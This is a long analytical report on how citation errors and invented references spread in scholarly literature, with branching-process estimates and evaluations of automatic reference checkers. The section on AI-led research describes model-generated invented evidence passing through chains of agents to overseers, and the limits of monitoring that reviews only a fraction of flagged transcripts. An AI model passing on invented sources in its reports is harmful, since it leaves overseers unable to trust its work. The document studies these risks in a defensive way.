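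That range is too high for the literature as a whole. All twelve papers were famous works by four physicists and their co-authors, because only famous papers collect enough misprints to analyse. A less prominent paper has fewer citations to copy from, so a larger share of the people who cite it must have found it directly. Simkin and Roychowdhury adjust for this with a second formula, where R\* is the share who consulted the original or a trusted source after counting those who found the paper directly:

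R\* ≈ R + (1 − R) × ln(2N + 1)/N

If R is 0.2, a paper with ten citations has an R\* of about 0.44. The average R\* over citations to papers in *Physical Review D* is about 0.33, so the copied share is about two thirds. This is a better estimate for ordinary references than 80%, though it still comes from physics and depends on the same model.

### Objections to the inference

Some authors repeat their own misprints rather than copying someone else's. Simkin and Roychowdhury found 39 such repeats among the 196 misprinted citations of the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, each in a paper that shared an author with an earlier paper containing the same misprint. Leaving out these repeats raises the simple estimate of R from 23% to 29%.

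Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, raised a more serious objection on a mailing list. The index groups different versions of a reference under one heading. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Garfield (2007) warned that if the heading contains a misprint, every paper under it may appear to share that misprint. The only way to be sure is to check the citing papers themselves.

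Simkin and Roychowdhury had already looked up 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the original articles and found that 72 matched the database. The other 16 were correct in the article, apart from small flaws such as a missing initial. If the same proportion of the 196 misprints were database errors, and all of those were repeats, R would rise from 23% to about 28%. Adding the correction for shared authors would bring it to about 37%, which would still mean that authors copied more than 60% of the citations.

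In the same discussion, Quentin Burrell of the Isle of Man International Business School complained that elementary arithmetic mistakes had led Simkin and Roychowdhury to treat copying as the only explanation. He accepted that their later work was less dogmatic, but pointed out that more than one model can fit the same data. Another member of the list, Steve Morris, asked whether anyone really believed that researchers blindly copy references. Xu and colleagues found in their survey that many do copy entries without checking them.

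The weakest step in the argument is inferring that people who copied a reference hadn't read the paper. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science* describes its author often reading a paper one day and looking up its publication details elsewhere on another. Garfield made the same point about authors who use a review article to find the details of something they once read. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they can't rigorously prove that copiers hadn't read the work, but consider it the simplest explanation. In 2002 they also argued that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the original would probably have noticed the mistake, but this doesn't apply to people who read the paper first and copied the reference afterwards.

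The difference matters for invented references, because nobody can have read a work that doesn't exist. Some people who copied a reference had read the real paper and only wanted its page number, so the copied share is an upper limit on how often people copy references to works they have never seen.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's data are also old, collected in late 2002 and early 2003, when authors had fewer ways to import a reference directly from a database. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* describes a more recent case, in which 21 papers exactly copied an incorrect citation from a well-known article about errors in the social sciences. But one example can't show whether authors copy more or less than they used to.

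### How the finding changed in the retelling

The abstract of the 2002 paper states that only about 20% of citers read the original. A footnote defines a "reader" as anyone who at least consulted a trusted source, such as the paper itself or a heavily used database. Someone who took the correct page number from a database and never opened the paper would therefore count as a reader, while someone who studied the paper closely but copied its page number from another reference list would not. The true share of citers who read the paper could be higher or lower than 20%.

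Most people who repeated the result left out the definition. Muir (2002), in *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, wrote in *New Scientist* that most scientists "do not bother to read the original". The newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity (2003) reported that four out of five citing authors did not read the paper, though it added that another physicist put the share who did at 50%. In 2026, *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* gave the result as 80% of authors not reading the full text of papers they cited, although misprints in page numbers can't show whether anyone read a full text.

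Simkin and Roychowdhury are partly to blame for the change, since they called their paper "Read before you cite!" and put the definition in a footnote. Every later version cites a real paper and a real figure of about 20%, so checking that the source exists would not reveal a problem. Only someone who read the footnote would notice the change.

### How claims change as authors pass them on

Authors copy distortions of content as well as misprints. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an older study in which Hoerman and Nowicke examined how papers quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. Cole and Cole had introduced three distortions when they quoted it. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions.

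In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the Harvard neurologist Greenberg traced what happened to a whole claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in myositis patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected all 242 PubMed papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them.

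The most influential evidence for the claim came from four experimental papers by the same laboratory. Six other experimental papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them, and five or fewer in each of the other seven patients. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones.

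Review articles made the support look much broader. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains of citations leading from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. The number of supportive paths grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007, to 220,553, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. These reviews contained no new data on the claim, so citing them added no independent evidence. Path counts exaggerate the growth, because one new citation can add thousands of paths. The number of supportive citations rose only sevenfold.

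Some papers misreported what they cited. Three described an experiment as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of its five patients. Others turned a hypothesis into a fact. Of 37 citations supporting the idea that β amyloid appears before other damage, nine led to papers that contained nothing about the timing. Greenberg calls these dead-end citations, and people were writing them long before language models existed.

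Greenberg studied only one claim, which he chose for its importance to patients. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a very different field. They collected 3,693 documents that stated, or were cited as sources for, the familiar figures that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as support provided original data. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in a document that gave no data or source for the figure, or didn't contain it at all. For example, at least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

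The figures could be right. Using a range of datasets and models, Puy and colleagues calculated that irrigation's share could be from 18% to 50% for two major grains and from 45% to 90% for water. But the literature makes both numbers look far more certain. Authors usually mention them in the opening lines of a paper to show why the subject matters. The survey by Fang and colleagues showed that reviewers give background citations like these the least attention.

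### A five-sentence letter about opioids

The best-known case of a distorted source is a letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. According to the text reprinted in Angry Bear's *The Risk of Opioid Addiction*, they found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for long-term pain.

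In 2017, Leung and colleagues examined all 608 citations the letter had received by the end of March that year. They found that 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 of the citing articles, or 81%, did not mention that the patients were in hospital. One article described patients with pain and no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

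Citations of the letter rose sharply in the mid-1990s, after the introduction of OxyContin, a long-acting opioid. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter was the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers convince doctors that addiction was not a concern. The citation counts can't establish how many prescriptions the letter influenced, but they do show that even a short source can be misused. The letter was five sentences long, as Becker pointed out in a *BMJ* editorial, so anyone with access to it could have checked it in under a minute.

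### How common unsupported citations are

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had compared medical texts with their sources. Together the studies covered about 32,000 "quotations", which in this research means any statements with a citation, not just word-for-word ones. An estimated 16.9% were wrong in some way, and 8.0% contained major errors, which usually means the source did not support the statement at all.

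In one of the earliest studies, researchers classed errors as major or minor. One major error was a statement that short-term memory was intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, when the cited sources never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor error, an author referred to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Error rates varied widely between the 46 studies, so a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The rates did not improve from 1984 to 2022. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%. The newer total of 16.9% is lower because the method changed. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the older studies, they got 17.0%.

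Nearly all of these citations predate the widespread use of chatbots, so the result gives a baseline for human authors. Major errors in citing real medical works were about thirty times as common as Zhao and colleagues estimated invented references to be in PubMed Central, although the two studies counted slightly different things.

These errors often affect important statements. Baethge and Jergas mention an earlier study by Baethge that rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the paper's message, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible. If invented references appear in similar places, few of them are incidental. But authors may use chatbots mostly to fill out background sections, in which case more of the invented references could be incidental.

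### A nonexistent work from before language models

Invented sources also predate AI. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

The most successful imaginary source is probably "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in the *Journal of Science Communications*. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistician in the Netherlands, noticed it in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. He thought a former colleague called Van de Geer might have written it, but he couldn't find the article. The publisher had made up the reference to show authors how to format their own.

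By October 2017, 398 publications in the Web of Science database had cited a paper that does not exist (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017, *The mystery of the phantom reference*). Nearly 90% were conference papers, most of them in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. Harzing noticed that the reference was often the first or last in the list, then found it as an example in a conference template. Authors were supposed to replace the template's text with their own, and some had forgotten to delete the reference.

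All the researchers Retraction Watch contacted for *The “phantom reference”* (2017) blamed some kind of mistake. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the reference, but the template had so many users that even this low error rate produced hundreds of citations.

The reference does little harm if it is only left in a list by mistake, but some papers used it as evidence. Harzing examined 12 of the most-cited papers that supposedly cited it and found that eight used it to support unrelated statements, on subjects such as semiconductors and blood pressure. In *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), she found the same fault in eight of 11 newer journal articles. She suspects that numbered references are partly responsible, because "[1]" doesn't show readers that the source is an article about writing. One author told Retraction Watch that the fake reference had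 somehow replaced a similar, correct one.

The total in Web of Science had passed 500 by 2019. Google Scholar, which covers more documents, listed 1,180 citations in November 2020, according to Rutgers (2020). Most of the citing authors probably got the reference directly from a template rather than from one another's papers. The number of papers citing it fell from 74 in 2016 to 19 in the first ten months of 2017, as Elsevier wound down the two Procedia series that had contained most of them. The yearly number of journal articles citing it stayed fairly stable. If authors had mainly copied the reference from one another, the hundreds of papers already containing it should have kept leading to new citations.

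The case is therefore strong evidence that authors and editors can overlook a nonexistent source, even one unrelated to the paper. We can't infer much from it about how readily authors copy such sources from one another, because nobody writing about semiconductors would look for an article on scientific writing. Later authors have much more reason to copy an invented reference that fits their subject.

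## An estimate of how far an invented reference spreads

The number of papers that cite an invented reference depends on how often later authors copy it. Nobody seems to have tracked a set of invented references from paper to paper, so the estimate below is a new calculation. It starts from the copying that Simkin and Roychowdhury measured with misprints, adds assumptions about how many authors look a reference up, and compares the result with recent papers. An average invented reference probably appears in one to three papers, and copying between papers is unlikely to make them multiply without limit.

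### From the copied share to a total

With a reproduction number of r, one invention leads on average to r repeats in later documents, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total settles at:

total occurrences = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The share of citations that are copied gives a starting value for r. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, almost everyone who cites a famous paper found it in an earlier paper that cites it, so each citation leads to about one more on average. If authors copy 80% of these citations, each one leads to 0.8 copies. The other 20% of authors consult the original or a trusted record, so if the work is invented, they find nothing and presumably leave it out. For an invented work, r is therefore 0.8, and the reference ends up in five papers.

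Their range for famous papers, a copied share of 70% to 90%, gives totals of 3.3 to 10. Their estimate for more ordinary physics papers, about two thirds, gives a total of 3.

Misprints offer a check on these totals, because they also spread mainly by copying. In the citations of the twelve famous papers, each distinct misprint appeared 3.7 times on average. The citation data for *Physical Review D* provide a larger sample. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that 5,735 of the more than 24,000 apparent papers in these data were misprinted references to other works. Together, these misprinted references had 17,382 citations, or about three each.

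### What happens when authors look the work up

The totals so far assume that would-be copiers never try to find the work. Suppose instead that a fraction d of them look it up, find nothing and drop it. Then:

r = copied share × (1 − d)

With a copied share of 80% and half of would-be copiers dropping the reference, r is 0.4 and the total is 1.7. Other combinations give these totals:

| Would-be copiers who look the work up and drop it | Copied share 67% | Copied share 80% | Copied share 90% |
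|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The copied share matters a lot if no authors check their references, but very little if half of them do. The more important unknown is therefore how many authors look up a reference and then drop it.

No study has measured that directly, but the survey by Xu and colleagues gives some idea of what authors do when a search fails. Of 84 people, 38 said they sometimes cite a work on the strength of its abstract or title when they can't find the full text. In the same survey, 75 people who use AI tools also said what they do when a tool gives them a reference with a broken link. Forty-five assume the work exists and look for it themselves, 24 discard the reference, and two keep it but delete the link. Not all authors drop a reference they can't find, so 50% is a guess somewhere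 in the middle.

The averages also hide large differences between inventions. Simkin and Roychowdhury treat the spread of citations as a branching process, like a family tree in which each citation has a random number of children. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare independent events, the chance that a reference ends up with exactly n occurrences is:

P(n) = (nr)ⁿ⁻¹ × e⁻ⁿʳ ÷ n!

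At r = 0.4, 67% of invented references never spread beyond the first paper, and about 1 in 270 reaches ten papers or more. At r = 0.8, 45% never spread and 12% reach ten or more.

The 43 citations to the nonexistent paper that Tay discusses are therefore hard to explain with a single low value of r. At r = 0.8, about 1 invention in 70 would be cited that often, but at r = 0.4 the chance is well below one in a million. Some inventions must spread far more easily than average, or many of the 43 authors got the title from somewhere other than one another's papers.

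Growth in the number of papers also raises r, since each year's authors write more reference lists than the previous year's. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that citations grow by about 5% a year, based on data from the 1970s and 1980s. If authors copy mostly from the previous year's papers, that growth would raise r from 0.8 to 0.84 and the total from 5 to about 6. At r = 0.4, it would hardly change the total. To push r above 1, the literature would have to grow by more than 25% a year if r starts at 0.8, and by more than 150% a year if it starts at 0.4.

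### What recent papers show

Authors may copy references from other papers much less than they did in 2002 and 2003, when Simkin and Roychowdhury collected their data. Xu and colleagues asked people where they mainly get a reference's details. Of the 84 who answered, 61 (72.6%) chose Google Scholar's cite button, which produces a formatted reference for a search result. Only four (4.8%) mainly copied entries from other papers.

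The 4.8% figure is uncertain. The survey's full results list that percentage for a kind of export from publishers' websites, not for copying. But the groups listed there add up to only 80 people, so the four copiers are probably missing from the list. Even if the figure is correct, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 12%. The question also covered only people's main source. In answer to a different question, 13 of 94 people said they often paste ready-made entries from the internet without checking them, and 26 said they rarely do.

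A copied share of 4.8% would give a total of 1.05 occurrences. That is probably too low, because authors can take a reference from another paper without copying its formatting. Sixty-two people in the survey said they find related work by following other papers' citations. Someone who does this and then uses the cite button has to search for the title first. That search is a rough check that the paper exists, and an invented reference should fail it unless Google Scholar has an entry for it.

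Some invalid references recur within the papers themselves. Xu and colleagues list the ten invalid titles that appeared most often in their eight conferences, which together account for 48 of the 739 invalid references. Ten of the 48 are first appearances and 38 are repeats, so at least 5% of the invalid references repeat an earlier one.

The most common of these references is a real paper cited under the wrong title. Sixteen papers cite "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real paper, from a 2020 machine learning conference, is called "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues found that the cite button on OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's papers, returns the wrong title. In many of the 16 papers, the error may have come from that button rather than from another paper.

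Without AugMix, repeats make up about 3% of the invalid references. Some of the other nine titles may also belong to real works. "Keeping neural networks simple by minimising the description length of the weights", for example, is almost the title of a well-known 1993 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp. Xu and colleagues traced one clear case in which later papers copied an incorrect reference from a paper at a leading conference. The list is good evidence that incorrect references spread, but weak evidence that wholly invented ones do.

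On the other hand, the conferences contain only a fraction of the papers in which a reference could recur. The wrong AugMix title had 220 citations in Google Scholar, so the 16 in the sample are about 7% of the total. If the sample caught 7% of every reference's occurrences, the branching formula predicts how many repeats Xu and colleagues should have seen:

| True value of r | Total occurrences per reference | Repeats visible in the sample |
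|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 38% |

The observed 5% is close to the prediction for r = 0.4. It is a minimum, because Xu and colleagues list only the ten most common titles, but the true figure is probably far below 38%. The tenth title appeared only twice, so no unlisted title can have appeared more than twice. If r were 0.8, many more titles would have appeared at least three times.

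This comparison is rough because it assumes that AugMix is typical and counts garbled titles of real works along with invented references. Many of the inventions also date from 2025, so later authors had little time to copy them before the sample ended. Still, the comparison makes the highest totals, 5 to 10 occurrences, look implausible for computer science.

### Why repeats no longer prove copying

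The argument from misprints relied on two authors rarely making the same mistake by chance. But two authors who ask the same model for a reference may get the same invented one, even if neither has seen the other's paper.

When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests to 13 models, an average of about 9% of the invented titles matched an earlier one. The share was under 1% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4. In Naser's test, 11% of the titles that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched no known work. Many of those were probably distorted versions of real titles, which a model is more likely to repeat because the real title influences its output each time.

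Models could therefore have produced a repeat rate of 5% in published papers without any copying. They probably didn't produce all of it, because real authors word their requests differently and use different models, and some of the repeats are older than chatbots. But the repeat rate no longer measures copying directly, as it did for Simkin and Roychowdhury. Comparing the papers that share a reference would give better evidence. If the later paper cites the earlier one and both give the same wrong page numbers, copying is the more likely explanation.

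The largest audit, by Zhao and colleagues, has a different problem. They accepted titles that several papers cite in Google Scholar, so their count misses invented references that have spread widely enough.

The branching formula gives an idea of how many occurrences the audit could miss. Suppose that r is 0.4 and that "several" means three or more papers. Only 15% of inventions reach three papers, but they account for 38% of all occurrences because each appears in more papers. In practice the audit would miss less than 38%, since recent inventions have not finished spreading and Google Scholar takes time to list them. But the rule still excludes the inventions that have spread most, so the audit can't show that inventions rarely spread.

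### Entries for works that don't exist

The estimate of 1.7 occurrences assumes that a search for an invented work finds nothing. Google Scholar's citation-only entries, which have no document behind them, undermine that assumption.

Xu and colleagues describe a paper at the 2024 USENIX Security conference that cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps", supposedly from a 2018 issue of *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*. Google Scholar lists the work, and the same group of researchers has cited it repeatedly. But the journal's archives contain no such article, and the volume and page numbers don't match its real issues. Xu and colleagues suspect that the researchers were citing an internal or restricted document. Someone who looked up the title would see an entry with several citations and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

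Such entries are becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives they studied.

To see how much this matters, suppose again that authors would copy 80% of references and that half of these would-be copiers look the work up. If 40% of the lookups find a citation-only entry and the author takes it as confirmation, only 60% of lookups still stop the reference:

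r = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.56

total = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

The total rises from 1.7 to 2.3. Copies would then make up 56% of all occurrences, compared with 40% before.

That calculation spreads the false confirmations evenly over all invented references. But everyone who searches for a particular one gets much the same result, because it either has an entry or doesn't. If 40% of invented references have an entry that satisfies everyone who looks, those reach five papers each on average and the rest reach 1.7, which makes the overall average 3.

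At worst, entries like these make checking useless and bring r back up to the copied share, 0.8 in this example. They could push it higher only if people also discovered invented works by searching the database rather than seeing them in a paper first. Simkin and Roychowdhury's model doesn't allow for that, since nobody would search for a misprint.

### Which inputs are measurements

| Input | Value | Basis |
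|---|---|---|
| Copied share | 67% to 90% | Inferred from misprints in physics citations collected in 2002 and 2003 |
| Authors who mainly copy entries from other papers today | 4.8% | Four of 84 people in a survey |
| Repeats among invalid references at eight conferences | At least 5% | Counted, but including garbled titles of real works |
| Share of each reference's occurrences that the conferences caught | 7% | Measured for AugMix, assumed for the rest |
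| Would-be copiers who look an invention up and drop it | 50% | Assumed |
| Lookups that find a citation-only entry and count it as confirmation | 40% | Assumed |

The calculation also assumes that an invented reference attracts as many new citations, for each existing one, as a famous physics paper does. Most probably attract fewer, because they tend to appear in one paper that few people read closely, often beside real references that would serve a later author equally well. This is the main reason to think the true total is nearer to one than to three.

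If so, the prediction that invented references would keep multiplying even after models stopped producing them is probably wrong for scholarly papers. An r of 0.56 means each generation of copies is a little over half the size of the one before, so most of the spread would end within a few rounds of copying. The invented references already in print would remain, as would any database entries created from them.

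### Reuse in training data

Models could also learn invented references from papers in their training data. Zhao et al. and Xu et al. both warn of this, but neither measured whether it happens.

The evidence on how models remember references suggests that the effect on any particular invented reference is small. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 reproduced a reference almost word for word only once it had about 1,200 citations, far more than the two or three papers in which an invented one might appear. The models that Topaz and colleagues tested don't seem to have memorised published inventions either, since they generally made up different ones.

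Web search is a more likely route. A model that opens a paper to answer a question can immediately copy an entry from the paper's reference list, however rare the entry is. Human authors can copy references in the same way, but a model can read far more reference lists.

### Research that passes from one model to another

In AI-assisted research, one model can write a report from another model's notes, and a person may see only the final result. In an account of scientists' work with GPT-5, OpenAI warned that the model sometimes hallucinated plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs, and that expert oversight was still essential. Since then, models have taken over much more of the research at the companies that build them.

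Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic described this change in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work ran entirely without people. Claude made these ratings itself after studying about 15,000 research tasks from the company's internal records.

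OpenAI reports a similar trend in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures measure how much work the models do, not how often their notes contain invented evidence. They matter here because people have fewer chances to notice invented evidence when a model finishes a task alone. Much of this work also involves code and experiments, so the invented evidence would more often be a test result than a journal article. The arithmetic is the same, but a checker would have to search the project's own records because library catalogues don't list test results.

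Suppose that one model takes notes on the literature, another turns the notes into a summary, and a third uses the summary to write a report for an overseer. An invention in the notes has to survive three hand-offs: from notes to summary, from summary to report, and from report to overseer. If someone or something checks the source with probability q at each hand-off, and a check always exposes an invention, the share that reaches the overseer is:

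(1 − q)³

An invented reference gets through 73% of the time if the chance of a check is 10%, and 12.5% of the time if it is 50%. The 10% figure is close to the rate at which people pointed at citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, but both chances of a check are assumptions, since that experiment involved people reading chatbot answers, not models reading one another's notes.

| Hand-offs | Reach the overseer with 10% checking | Reach the overseer with 50% checking |
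|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |

A longer process catches more invented references if each hand-off adds an independent check. If nobody checks, the extra steps do harm, because the overseer is further from the source and sees only a polished report.

Checks by similar models are unlikely to be independent. If every model searches the same database, a citation-only entry will mislead all of them. Suppose that 40% of inventions have such an entry and that each hand-off has a 50% chance of a check. All of the inventions with an entry get through, along with 12.5% of the others:

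0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.475

Almost half of the invented references would reach the overseer, nearly four times as many as when every lookup works. Adding more checks of the same kind could not bring that share below 40%.

Human review can't fill that gap at the rates Anthropic reports for its own agents. Its monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to 凤凰网. That is about 1 in 2,000. Another system checks agents' actions in advance and blocks dangerous ones, but an invented source in research notes probably wouldn't trigger it. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor measurements like these.

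Shared notes create a further risk, because r can easily exceed 1. A scholarly reference spreads only when an author happens to see it and chooses to use it, whereas a company might send the same notes to many agents at once. If m reports draw on each document and each of them has a probability q of checking the source:

r = m × (1 − q)

With five reports per document and 10% checking, r is 4.5. If the same pattern continued for three rounds, one invented reference would appear in about 117 documents, including the original notes. To bring r below 1, the agents would have to catch more than 80% of invented references at every step. An overseer who found the same source in several reports might mistake them for independent evidence.

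The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and real agents would often leave out a source they didn't need. But the example shows why the timing of a check matters. Looking up the source while it is still in the original notes protects every report that draws on them, while catching the invention in one finished report leaves it in all the others.

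## What automatic checks can and cannot verify

An invented source does the least harm if someone catches it before other reports draw on it, so checks need to be quick enough to run on every reference. Several programs now do this. Xu and colleagues describe in detail how theirs works. They built the program, CiteVerifier, for their audit of conference papers. It rarely flags a real reference, but most of its flags are false alarms.

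### How an existence check works

CiteVerifier uses a standard program called GROBID to split each entry in a reference list into its parts, such as title, authors and year. CiteVerifier then looks for the title in its own store of past results, then in DBLP and Google Scholar, and then on the open web, stopping when it finds a match. If every search fails, GROBID may have split the entry incorrectly, so a language model splits it again and CiteVerifier repeats the searches.

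The program then compares the cited title with the closest one it found. It uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other. A common way to convert this into a score from 0 to 1 is:

similarity = 1 − distance ÷ length of the longer title

Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9. Only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references that language models generated. The AugMix reference with the wrong title fails with a score just under 0.6, because correcting it means adding "data processing" and removing "under data shift", about 33 characters in a title of 78.

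CiteVerifier can accept a long title that differs from the real one by a short word. It also ignores author names, so it accepts a real title with invented authors. *Hallucination Detector* describes a tool that relies mainly on authors, because invented references tend to combine a plausible title with authors who match no real paper. That tool misses invented references that happen to resemble a single real paper in both title and authors.

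To estimate how many invalid references CiteVerifier had missed, Xu and colleagues checked 400 that it had accepted and found that all were valid. But with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Among 2.2 million references, that would mean roughly 16,500 missed invalid references, more than twenty times the 739 they found.

### Why a flag is not enough to accuse an author

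Of the 2,530 references that CiteVerifier flagged, 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites, code repositories or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739, or 29%, were invalid. Some of those were garbled references to real works, so only 24% of all the flagged references cited works that nobody could find. Sixteen research assistants spent a month on these checks, or roughly an hour per flag if they worked full time.

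Anyone who accused authors on the strength of these flags alone would usually be wrong, even though the tool wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in a thousand. The reason is that inventions are rarer still. If p is the share of references that are false, d is the share of false references that a checker flags, and f is its false alarm rate (the share of real references it flags), then:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

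*HALLMARK* compares checkers on 2,526 references. It counts a reference as false if it is invented or if it cites a real work with wrong details. It assumes that 2% of the references a conference receives are false. The last column below applies the formula to some of the paper's results.

| Checker | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
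| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 still raised false alarms when it had database access. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, but no database is complete. The last checker in the table avoids this by sending the model only the references that a rule-based program can't settle. Its result is probably inflated, because the researchers developed that program alongside the test.

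False alarms also accumulate over a reference list. For an honest author with 40 references, and assuming that the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)⁴⁰

If errors are independent, a paper with 40 genuine references has a 3% chance of at least one false alarm at CiteVerifier's false alarm rate of about 0.08%, and an 87% chance at Gemini's 5%. Authors who cite recent work are at greater risk, since GPT-5.1's false alarm rate without lookups rose from 41% on the main test to 76% for papers from 2024 and 2025.

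Published tools have the same difficulty. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents, and 33 of the references were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty references. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but all five flagged at least 28% of the good references, which is too many for automatic penalties.

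Models can do worse than chance when asked whether a reference is valid. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models, with search switched on, 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid. The models judged 38% correctly on average. The best, ERNIE, scored 56% by calling nearly everything invalid, including 88% of the valid references. The newer Claude models in *HALLMARK* did far better, though on references that were mostly artificial.

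A program can also learn to spot invented references from their wording alone. Given one invented and one real reference, Naser's program ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% for a model left out of its training. This could help an editor decide what to look up first, but wording doesn't prove that a reference is invented. A failed search doesn't prove it either, since 8 of 75 references that Naser's database check had classed as hallucinated were real.

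An editor who confirms that a work doesn't exist still has to find out how it got into the paper. Researchers may cite an internal document that outsiders can't find, or forget to delete an example from a template. The evidence justifies asking the authors for a copy of the source, but it doesn't show that they used AI or meant to deceive anyone.

### Letting models repair their references

Two tests from April 2026 gave models a tool for correcting their references. Rao and colleagues tested urlhealth, a short program that reports whether a link opens and, if it doesn't, whether the Wayback Machine has an old copy. The models answered 435 questions and could replace bad links before finishing. Rao and Callison-Burch tested clibib, which fetches a paper's details from databases so that the model doesn't have to generate them itself.

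| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failed links, GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Failed links, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Failed links, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Reference fields correct, three models together | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| References with every field correct, three models together | 50.9% | 78.3% |

The failure rates reported for links after repair are probably too low. Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.6%. The program could not classify another 20%, often because websites blocked it. In a sample of unclassified links from all three models, 89% worked or were merely blocked, so the rest could add about two percentage points to the failure rate. It is safest to conclude that GPT-5.1's failure rate fell from 16% to a few percent, which is still a large improvement.

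The urlhealth tool helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

Clibib worked best when the model first wrote an entry using web search and then, in a separate step, corrected it against the database record. This introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and corrected in one process. The measured improvements for both methods may be overstated, because Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to help compile the correct answers. In the two-step version, the program looked up each paper using details from the test's own records, which a writer would not have for a paper the model invented.

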